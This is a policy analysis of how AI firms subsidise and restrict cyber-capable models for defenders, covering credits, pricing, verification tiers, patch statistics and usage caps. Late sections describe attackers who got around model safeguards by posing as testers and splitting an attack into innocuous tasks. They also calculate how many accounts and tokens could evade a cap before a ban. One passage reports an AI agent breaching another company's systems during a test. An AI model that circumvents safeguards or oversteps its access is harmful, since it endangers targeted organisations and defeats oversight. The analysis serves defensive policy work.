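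Open-source software has received money as well as credits. Anthropic donated $2.5 million to two security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August it set up a $35 million fund to give credits to organisations that help maintainers repair their projects or automate the search for flaws, starting with a few large grants (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Individual maintainers can apply for access through another programme, Claude for Open Source. OpenAI started a scheme for maintainers, Patch the Planet, on 22 June (OpenAI, 2026).

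OpenAI made the largest commitment on 3 September, when it announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which subsidises its Daybreak service for water systems, community banks and other poorly funded defenders. It had already offered up to $1 million in free credits and technical help to states and utilities after attacks on US water systems.

A week later OpenAI offered a discount to every federal, state, local and tribal government in the United States. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), governments pay no licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and half the usual price for usage from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. They don't have to commit to a minimum spend.

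### Can defenders use $1 billion in six months?

OpenAI wants defenders to use the September commitment by early March 2027, an average of about $5.5 million a day. Half of that time has passed, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how much defenders have used.

The target looks ambitious. In the British government project described earlier, nine organisations spent £13,000 on tokens in a month, or roughly $2,000 each. At that rate, it would take about 83,000 organisations to use $1 billion in six months. Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces when OpenAI made the commitment, so each would have had to use $500,000 to reach the target. They included security companies and law enforcement agencies as well as the kinds of defenders that OpenAI now wants to reach. An organisation that scanned all its code every day would use far more than the British teams did in their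 weekly sessions, but it would also need people to deal with the results.

OpenAI describes the $1 billion in one passage as entirely subsidised access, and in another as also covering training, technical support and partnerships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* calls it credit against OpenAI's own products. If some of it pays for training, defenders need to use fewer tokens to reach the $1 billion target.

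How much defenders use their access may depend on training. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of US public bodies with computer security. The pilot combines access to Daybreak with guided training for an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI hasn't said how large that group is.

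OpenAI advertises the credits publicly on its *Daybreak* page, but *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding or a particular timeline. A utility therefore can't count on them when it plans next year's budget.

### What vetted defenders pay

Under Project Glasswing's terms, the partners Anthropic had selected would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after using up their credits. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic then sold to the public, though the partners' model was stronger.

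The premium lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners at $10 and $50, and said it was about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat better. A partner whose credits lasted until then would never have paid the April price. The table follows the price of an analysis that reads one million tokens and writes 200,000, without any discount for cached input:

| Launch in 2026 | Restricted model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Cost of the analysis | Same analysis with the public model |
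|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | $25 and $125 | $50 | $10 (Opus 4.6) |
| June | Mythos 5 | $10 and $50 | $20 | $20 (Fable 5) |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $16 | $16 (Fable 5.2) |

Since June, vetted defenders have paid no more per token than the public, and Mythos will do security work that Fable's safeguards block. When Fable 5 came out, it passed such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that this would sometimes happen to legitimate security work too (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

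Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the latest price cut, which took effect on 9 November according to CloudZero, a company that helps businesses track computing costs. But CloudZero also cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, cost about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1. A defender who uses that setting on Mythos 5.2 may therefore pay more for each task despite the lower price per token.

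### Safety, scarce computers or sales?

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In June it expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that some people suspected the real reason was that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to sell the model widely, and that Anthropic replied it had acted purely for safety.

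There is some evidence that computing power was scarce. A leaked draft quoted by WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, called the model "very expensive for us to serve". *Release tension* cites the high price as another sign of scarcity, and notes that Anthropic had recently limited customers' use of Claude at busy times. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, then remove it until there was enough capacity.

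But Anthropic still restricts Mythos while selling Fable to anyone. Only their safeguards differ, so the two presumably need about the same computing power, and a shortage of it can't explain the restriction. That suggests Anthropic's main concern is now misuse. In April, when there was no public version to compare, either a shortage or concern about misuse could have explained the restriction.

The price is harder to interpret because Anthropic cut it by 60% in nine weeks for a model at least as good as the earlier one. Anthropic may have found a much cheaper way to run the model, or it may have set the first price well above its costs, perhaps to limit demand.

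Restricting a model can also serve a company's commercial interests. In *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), the technology analyst Thompson considers two such motives alongside safety and scarce computing power, namely winning contracts with large businesses and preventing Chinese rivals from training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic already tries to prevent such copying on Fable 5 by passing suspected attempts to a weaker model. *Release tension* adds that a restricted release gives AI developers more power over companies that build products on their models. These arguments show that Anthropic could benefit from restricting Mythos, but not that it did so for that reason.

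OpenAI's discount for governments looks much more like an effort to win customers. It covers ordinary use of ChatGPT as well as security work, and comes with training to help public servants become "confident AI users". GSA, the US agency that negotiated the deal, describes it as a 50% discount on use across ChatGPT models. The discount extends to Daybreak Blue, which is for common defensive work, but not to Daybreak Red, which is for the most demanding tasks. An official who uses ChatGPT to summarise letters therefore gets a bigger discount than a government team that uses Red to test whether attackers could break into a power grid.

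OpenAI also had its reputation to consider when it announced the $1 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents had breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, during a test in July. The announcement came on the same day as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. The timing would fit a desire for better publicity, but also a desire to help defenders as soon as a more dangerous model came out.

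### What does a dollar of credit cost the giver?

Companies count credits at list price, but their own cost is usually lower. In *The Supply and Demand of AI Tokens*, the analyst Dylan Patel estimates Anthropic's profit margin at 72% or more. If that margin holds for usage paid for with credits, serving $1 worth of tokens costs Anthropic at most 28 cents.

The company also loses money if the credits replace a sale. This happens when the recipient would have paid anyway, or when the computers are full and a paying customer has to wait. With *m* as the margin and *s* as the share of used credits that replace a sale, the cost is:

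cost to the giver = credits used × (1 − *m* + *m* × *s*)

Full use of the $100 million in Glasswing credits would cost Anthropic about $28 million if none of that use replaced sales, $64 million if half did, and $100 million if all did. Unused credits cost nothing. Credits for Apple or Google are therefore likely to cost Anthropic more than credits for a volunteer who would otherwise have bought nothing.

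OpenAI's margin may differ, but if it were also 72%, $1 billion of fully used credits would cost it between $280 million and $1 billion. Selling at half price would still leave a profit of 22 cents per dollar of list price, so the government discount may not cost OpenAI anything overall.

The company also sets the list price it uses to value its gift. Input and output tokens that cost $100 million at Mythos Preview's price would cost $32 million at Mythos 5.2's.

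### Who counts as a defender?

Anthropic now checks most security customers through the system described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. The programme has had three tiers since October. Approval relaxes the safeguards on Anthropic's models but doesn't lower the price, so defenders who need credits have to get them separately.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
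|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. They must also declare that they protect their accounts with a second login check and replace the keys their software uses to reach the model at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require stronger login checks and stop accepting long-lived keys.

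Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence of their work. A testing firm can show recent public credit for finding a flaw, or accreditation from a recognised body. A small firm without either must have been registered for at least a year and have two testers with suitable certificates. It must also provide a client reference or an example of recent work. This should stop an attacker who has just set up a company, but it also excludes honest new firms.

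Security firms need separate approval to use the models for clients. Their staff must operate the models and review the results, and clients never see the raw output. A water utility with no specialists could benefit this way through a supplier, as IAPS recommended.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI automatically approves every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue. However, as The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* points out, OpenAI hasn't defined which independent open-source projects qualify for its credits.

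### Why US organisations come first

OpenAI presents its September programme partly as a way to protect services that Americans rely on. It planned to extend the programme to partner countries within weeks. On 23 September it offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, which faces persistent Russian cyberattacks.

Anthropic says the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, and it has widened access to Mythos in consultation with the US government. After the June release, the government used export controls to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that the government had approved. The government also helps review every application for Specialized Access.

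Some foreign defenders also have access. Project Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a report that these included France, India, Japan and others friendly to the United States. A hospital in a country without such ties is less likely to get help, though it may need it just as badly.

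### A federal programme

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the US government should do more to choose who gets access, because AI companies can't see the classified intelligence that would show which systems are most at risk. They also found that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved in the companies' early programmes than large technology firms were.

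Under their plan, White House officials would set up a task force that included the intelligence agencies. Agencies would identify the security work that could benefit most from AI, and the government would then negotiate access with the developers. The agreements would cover agencies, their contractors and other important defenders, and would give them continued access as better models arrived. In return, the government could help developers protect their models from theft.

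Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want these agreements to include cheaper models as well as the strongest ones. They estimated that Mythos cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which would make it too expensive for many defenders to use all the time. If a smaller model can handle routine checks, a government could protect many more systems by buying that model for them instead of Mythos.

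OpenAI's September discount partly overlaps with this, but only government bodies get the discount automatically. A private electricity company or government contractor still has to apply for credits or pay the usual price. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* proposes public grants, training and technical help for critical infrastructure as well as state and local governments. It also suggests incentives for AI companies to support the most important defenders.

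A federal programme could also search software written for the government, which the companies' programmes largely leave out. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that national laboratories and AI developers build tools for hospitals and utilities that can't easily shut down their systems to install a fix. The tools would recommend other ways to protect those systems.

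## Does subsidised access make defenders safer?

Subsidised access has helped defenders find far more software flaws, but there is much less evidence that it has prevented attacks. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629. AI did most of the searching, but people still had to check the findings, write the fixes and install them, and usage credits can't pay their wages. In a theoretical model, funding a few defenders could lead many others to improve their security, but only under assumptions that may not hold in practice.

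### Can a few funded defenders change the rest?

In *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) model 100 attackers and 100 defenders. Each attacker decides whether to attack. Each defender chooses either strong defence, which uses advanced AI tools, or weak defence, which uses basic public ones. In their main example, they assume that strong defence stops 82% of attacks and weak defence stops 75%, but that strong defence costs about twice as much.

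A defender under attack receives:

payoff = (chance that the defence holds × benefit) − cost − (chance that it fails × loss)

For strong defence, this is 0.82 × 0.75 − 0.41 − 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.1654. For weak defence, it is 0.75 × 0.55 − 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.1875. The same assumptions give the other payoffs:

| | Strong defence | Weak defence |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff when attacked | 0.1654 | 0.1875 |
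| Defender's payoff when not attacked | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Attacker's payoff from attacking | −0.508 | 0.30 |

Each defender does slightly better with weak defence, whether or not anyone attacks. But attackers lose by attacking strong defenders and gain by attacking weak ones. If every defender chose strong defence, the attackers would give up and each defender would get a payoff of 0.34. When every defender chooses weak defence to save money, the attacks continue and each gets 0.1875.

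The players don't plan ahead. From time to time, one of them looks at another's payoff and may copy what they do:

chance of copying = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × payoff advantage))

Here *β* is how strongly players respond to a difference in payoff. If *β* is 1, a strong defender under attack who compares itself with a weak one switches 50.6% of the time, and a weak defender who compares itself with a strong one switches 49.4% of the time. Over many comparisons, this small difference pushes the defenders towards weak defence.

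Bashir and colleagues then add a few committed defenders, such as government agencies or security companies, who always choose strong defence. Even three of them make strong defence much more common, because others copy them. But without a subsidy, the population doesn't reliably keep choosing it. If somebody pays the committed defenders' costs, about 6 in 100 are enough that the population usually ends up with strong defence and no attacks.

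### Where the six comes from

The model spreads the subsidy over all 100 defenders when it calculates how attractive strong defence looks. With *z* funded defenders, it adds *z* ÷ 100 × 0.41 to the payoff. Under attack, strong defence starts 0.0221 behind, so a calculation made for this report gives the number needed to close the gap:

*z* = 100 × 0.0221 ÷ 0.41 = 5.4

At least six defenders therefore need funding. This number depends heavily on the cost of strong defence. If that cost rises from 0.41 to 0.51, the gap grows to 0.1221 and the same rule gives 24 defenders. If it falls to 0.38, strong defence already has the higher payoff and nobody needs a subsidy. Six in a hundred is therefore a poor target for a real programme unless its costs have been measured.

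The rule also assumes that the other 94 defenders respond to a payoff they won't receive. A water utility that copies its funded neighbours sees an average payoff of 0.19 under attack, but it pays the full cost itself and gets 0.1654. Once it notices the difference, it has a reason to switch back. It would probably also know from the start that its neighbours got the tool for free.

The same money could avoid this problem. Fully funding six defenders costs 6 × 0.41 = 2.46. Spread over all 100 defenders, that would pay for a 6% discount on strong defence, which would actually raise everyone's payoff by 0.0246. In this model, a small discount for everyone works as well as full funding for a few and doesn't require misleading anyone.

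Funding a few utilities could still be better if they made strong defence cheaper for those that followed. They might publish instructions or help a supplier adapt its product. If this cut the cost for other utilities by more than 5.4%, copying the first few would make sense even without a subsidy.

Some of the benefit in the model is the subsidy itself. With ten committed defenders, funding raises defenders' average welfare from 0.274 to 0.315. This increase of 0.041 equals ten subsidies of 0.41 averaged over 100 defenders, and the model doesn't subtract the cost to whoever pays.

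To see whether their result depended on the chosen values, Bashir and colleagues also ran 10,000 games with random ones. They focused on games in which strong defence makes attacking less attractive:

| Committed defenders | Use of strong defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.4% |
| Six, without a subsidy | 80.6% | 10.8% |
| Six, with a subsidy | 99.8% | 8.8% |

More than half of the fall in successful attacks came before anyone received a subsidy. The final drop also looks too large for a subsidy worth only 6% of the cost. A diagram in the paper shows the subsidy cutting the cost of strong defence to zero. If the simulations did that for every defender, they tested something closer to free access for all defenders than to funding for six of them.

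Finally, the model assumes that attackers never obtain the subsidised tool. If they did, and both kinds of defence became seven percentage points less likely to hold, then by the same rule it would take 11 funded defenders to make strong defence worthwhile. If the tool also made it about 45% cheaper to attack a strong defender, such attacks would become profitable, and attackers would no longer give up even if every defender adopted strong defence. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers in their model are all alike and don't adapt as real ones would.

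### How many flaws have defenders fixed?

Anthropic has published results from Project Glasswing, mostly about finding flaws. In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

By October the total was much higher. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of them had so far been rated high or critical. The Glasswing count comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as great. That estimate will be too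 high if partners with more to report were more likely to answer.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own software, the fix doesn't appear in Anthropic's public records. Those records cover only the flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects.

The findings in open-source software can be followed from discovery to repair. The May figures below come from Anthropic's first update and from the dashboard text that Coopersmith posted to a security mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

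| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, the number of reports grew by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take almost four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported no more. This estimate is rough because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November count, and some reports may need no patch.

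The security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a repair rate of about 0.6%. The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, while the dashboard for the same day counts 629 patches. The comparison also includes tens of thousands of possible flaws that maintainers could not have been expected to fix, because nobody had reported them. The dashboard's 12% is a fairer measure of what happens after a report arrives, but it is also low.

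Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger jumped from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck also interprets this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump is better evidence that the model reports the same flaw more than once, which still wastes the time of whoever sorts the reports.

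As far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited few of these flaws. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two. One was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and the other was in a file-sharing program. We can't tell from the count alone whether maintainers fixed the other 440 in time or attackers would never have bothered with most of them.

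There is little direct evidence that subsidised access has prevented harm. Anthropic gives one example, in which Claude Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, so finding flaws in the bank's software would not have stopped the transfer.

### Who checks the reports and writes the patches?

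Once AI has found a possible flaw, someone has to check whether it is real. Six outside security firms do this for Anthropic by reproducing the problem, judging how serious it is and writing a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, or about 17%. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed as "true positives", meaning real bugs. But some of these may not be worth a maintainer's time. Some had already been reported, and others are unlikely to be fixed, perhaps because an attacker could never reach the faulty code.

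Anthropic can report more flaws by skipping the review, but maintainers then have to do that work. It sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without review, sometimes because a project had asked for unreviewed findings. According to VulnCheck, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had 34 published reports after Anthropic launched a scanning service for open-source projects. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. They had not yet assessed the other nine.

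Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they have time to write patches. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Suppose a volunteer has six hours a week and needs one hour to check a report and five to repair the flaw, so they can deal with one flaw a week. If the AI already finds ten flaws a week, enough credits to find twenty won't lead to any more repairs. If the AI drafts the patch and cuts the repair to two hours, the volunteer can deal with two flaws a week.

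Credits for writing patches may therefore do more good than credits for finding flaws. Anthropic's $35 million credit fund covers both and, according to TNW (2026), will also pay for designs that prevent whole classes of attack. But AI-written patches need checking because, as The Hacker News notes, they can introduce new flaws. Anthropic's scanning tool requires a person to approve every patch.

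Companies seem to fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers fix the flaws reported to them. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses repairing their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process.

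Subsidised credits probably lead to fixes fastest at the companies that least need the subsidy, while volunteer projects may not have enough people to use the results.

Sharing staff is one possible answer. In June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, which gives critical open-source projects a shared team for responding to security problems. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that its roughly 20 founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A volunteer who maintains a small library could hand some of the sorting to this team. Free model use alone would not make that possible.

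### Why fixes arrive late

A patch protects only the people who install it, and many organisations are slow to do so. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

The paper calls such firms "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software, employ few security staff and often spend more only after an attack. Until recently, this could be a reasonable gamble, because vulnerable companies outnumbered skilled attackers and many weren't valuable enough to attack. If AI makes attacks much cheaper, these companies will become worth attacking even though their security hasn't changed.

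Free access to a model changes little for a company that already knows which updates it has missed. The model may help the company list its equipment, test an update or decide which repair is most urgent. But somebody still has to choose a time to stop the machines, and at a water utility a failed update could shut down the supply. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world, including airports, so companies have good reason to test updates carefully before installing them.

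*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into better protection for the organisations most in need. Besides access, hospitals and utilities need money, trained staff and the ability to supervise a new tool without interrupting their work. Higher pay would not quickly solve the staffing problem, because training people could take years and richer industries want to hire them too.

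Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments first decide which defenders matter most, then help turn AI models into tools those defenders can use, and finally send engineers to install them. National laboratories could test the tools on simulated copies of industrial equipment, so a mistake would not stop a real pump. An existing US programme does something similar for hospitals, spending more than $40 million on automated ways to find and patch flaws in their equipment. One of its teams is building simulated hospitals for testing.

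*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise recommends giving local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects both money and technical expertise. It finds that AI can speed up monitoring and some repairs, but that the best results still come from controlled or pilot settings. A utility with decades-old equipment may not be able to reproduce those results.

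The argument that access alone isn't enough is weaker where a supplier can fix a bug for all its customers. Cloudflare, which helps run and protect many websites, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. When it repairs systems it operates, its customers benefit without installing anything.

When customers must install fixes themselves, faster discovery of flaws may increase the danger for those who are slowest to do so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days, instead of its usual 90, to fix serious flaws before it publishes the details. A shorter deadline may encourage faster repairs, but it could also expose customers who have no patch yet or haven't installed one.

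### What would a fair test look like?

Even if Glasswing's partners now suffer fewer attacks, subsidised access might not be the reason. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that partners have to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Anthropic also gives priority to essential infrastructure and critical open-source projects. Such organisations might have improved faster than others without any help, or attracted more attacks because of their importance.

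Counting every patch as a benefit of Glasswing would exaggerate what the programme achieved, because some fixes would have happened anyway. VulnCheck found several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. In one case, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

A randomised trial would deal with both problems. Suppose 600 water utilities qualify for credits but there is money for only 300. A lottery could choose which utilities get credits first, and the others could get theirs a year later. Because the order would be random, any large difference between the groups during that year would probably be due to the credits. The lottery would also be reasonably fair, since every utility would eventually get credits.

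The trial should measure how long utilities take to install important fixes, as well as how many suffer a break-in. A count of flaws found would mainly reflect whether utilities had used the tool. Break-ins matter most, but they are rare and utilities may not notice them. A utility with better tools might report more attacks because it detects more. Outside testers could avoid this problem by checking both groups the same way, without knowing which utilities had received credits.

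Patching times are easier to study than break-ins because a trial needs fewer utilities to detect a difference. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 5% of utilities suffer a break-in each year and credits cut that to 3.3%. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 2,150 utilities in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If credits cut the average patching time by 15 days, with a standard deviation of 40 days, about 110 in each group would be enough.

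A third group that received both credits and regular help from an engineer would be especially useful. If credits alone had little effect but credits with an engineer led to much faster patching, companies and governments should spend more on staff. If the two groups did equally well, the worry about staffing would look exaggerated. A fourth group with an engineer but no credits could show whether the AI made any difference.

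The groups could still affect each other. If one utility finds a flaw in a widely used control system, the manufacturer may send the fix to every customer, including utilities without credits, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. Attackers might also switch from better-defended utilities to those still waiting for credits, which would make the credits look more effective than they were. To detect this, researchers could give credits to a quarter of eligible utilities in some regions and three-quarters in others, then compare how the utilities without credits fared in each.

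Where a lottery isn't possible, a staggered start can give a rougher estimate. Glasswing's first partners joined in April and about 150 more received invitations in June, so researchers could compare the two groups in the weeks between. Suppose the April partners cut their average repair time from 40 days to 25, while the later group, still without access, went from 45 to 40. The estimated benefit would be 10 days, which is the first group's 15-day improvement minus the 5 days that both groups might have gained anyway. But that estimate would be too high if the April partners, which included some of the world's largest technology companies, would have improved faster than the later group even without access.

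The published Glasswing figures count the flaws participants found and, for some open-source projects, the flaws maintainers patched. They have no comparison group and don't come from either kind of test. Anthropic could also publish repair times for both waves of partners without revealing any unpatched flaws.

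## What can usage caps do that prices cannot?

A usage cap can hold back an attacker whom no realistic price would deter, because customers get the same allowance however rich they are. It also limits how much an attacker can do before the company notices and closes the account. But attackers can weaken both effects by opening more accounts, and a cap tight enough to interrupt an attack would also interrupt a lot of ordinary security work.

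### How much can an attacker do before a ban?

In the spending model, price hardly restrained an attacker who had $100,000 at stake and bought 100 million tokens. A cap of 5 million tokens a day would make the same attacker wait 20 days for those tokens. AISI found that models succeed more often with larger token budgets, so an attacker who loses the account halfway through the 20 days is less likely to break in.

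How far the attacker gets depends on how quickly the company acts:

tokens used before a ban ≤ accounts × cap × detection time

If an attacker has 20 accounts, each capped at 5 million tokens a day, and the company takes three days to find and ban them all, the attacker can use at most 20 × 5 million × 3 = 300 million tokens. That is enough for three full attempts on a cyber range like "The Last Ones", which allows 100 million tokens per attempt. At Claude Mythos Preview's April success rate of 30%, three attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success. If the company halved either the cap or the detection time, the attacker would have enough tokens for only one full attempt.

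Three days may be optimistic, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen account key for about three weeks. In three weeks, the 20 accounts could use 2.1 billion tokens, enough for 21 attempts.

The period that a cap covers matters as much as its size. A cap of 150 million tokens a month allows the same monthly use as 5 million a day, but it lets an attacker use the whole allowance on the first day. An attacker with 20 accounts who is banned on day three could use 3 billion tokens under the monthly cap, compared with 300 million under the daily cap. A daily cap is safer, but it inconveniences a security team that does all its scanning in one weekend.

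Companies' published caps are far looser than the one in the example. Anthropic's lowest standard cap is $500 a month, enough for five full attempts at the $85 that AISI spent on a run with Claude Opus. Some new customers start with lower limits, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

### From manual quotas to automatic tiers

OpenAI used caps as a safety measure from the start of its business. In June 2020 it began giving developers access to GPT-3, an early language model, and reviewed their applications before they went live. On the review form, developers were asked who would use the application, how many tokens it needed and how they would prevent misuse. Staff usually approved the application, refused it or asked a question within two working days. Developers paid only for the tokens they used, about $60 per million for the davinci model, so the cap was a separate limit from the price.

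Manual review became harder as OpenAI's business grew. By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were working with it, according to *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021). That November, OpenAI (2021) dropped its waiting list but kept the review. A later OpenAI form let developers launch without waiting for an answer, as long as they followed the rules and sent an identifier for each user. They could ask for a larger quota afterwards.

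OpenAI also learned that a cap can limit the wrong thing. It had restricted the length of each answer because it feared that propagandists would produce long misleading articles. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that a pilot study found the limit had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI came to believe that the greater risk might be short posts, which a length limit would not prevent.

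Automatic tiers have since replaced most of the manual work. OpenAI now raises a customer's limits when their total purchases reach certain thresholds. Anthropic used to do the same, and $40 of purchases was enough to reach its second tier. A rich attacker can pay to move up in such a system. According to Anthropic's current help page, deposits and purchases no longer move customers up a tier.

Subscriptions also need caps because subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so each extra token is free until they reach a limit. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers, to start on 28 August alongside its existing five-hour limits. It told VentureBeat that demand for its coding tool had been unprecedented, and that people who shared accounts or resold access were affecting performance for everyone. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that some customers ran the tool around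 the clock, and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. Anthropic expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

### Is the cap for safety or for capacity?

A usage cap meant to limit attackers should count cached input, because an attacker's agent relies on it at every step, and should stay in place even when the company has computing capacity to spare. If the cap is only meant to conserve capacity, the company can leave out cached input, which takes little computing power to process, and can loosen the cap when it gets more computers, as Anthropic did after its deal with SpaceX.

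By that test, most current caps are meant to manage capacity. Anthropic leaves cached input out of its per-minute limits. OpenAI says its limits protect against misuse, but its example is someone who floods the service with requests to overload it, which would harm OpenAI and its customers rather than an outside party such as a hospital. OpenAI also advises its largest customers to increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A customer who follows that advice can still increase their use tenfold in an hour and a half, so the advice prevents sudden surges but would hardly delay an attacker.

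The lower starting limits for new customers are closer to a safety measure, and Anthropic describes them as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. The weekly limits of 2025 are harder to classify because resellers broke Anthropic's rules and may have served attackers, but Anthropic complained about the load on its systems.

OpenAI gives the clearest example of a safety cap in its advice to developers who build on its models. To prevent high-volume misuse, it suggests that they limit each user's daily, weekly or monthly use, and either stop users who exceed the limit or have a person review them. Review can also help detect misuse sooner. Honest users can get a higher limit by explaining their project, but an attacker has to invent an explanation for a reviewer who may look through the account.

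### Would a cap have stopped known attacks?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. The attackers pretended to be security testers and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them.

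Anthropic says that at the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. No human team could work that fast, but today's standard limits would allow that rate even from a single account. Three requests a second is 180 a minute, and Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 1,000 a minute on older Opus models and 4,000 on Fable 5.2.

A tight cap on tokens would have caused the group more trouble. Suppose it made 5,000 requests in a day and each used about 120,000 tokens, like the median step in the TraceLab recordings of developers' coding agents. That makes 600 million tokens, so with a daily cap of 5 million tokens per account, the group would have needed 120 accounts. Anthropic hasn't said how many the group had.

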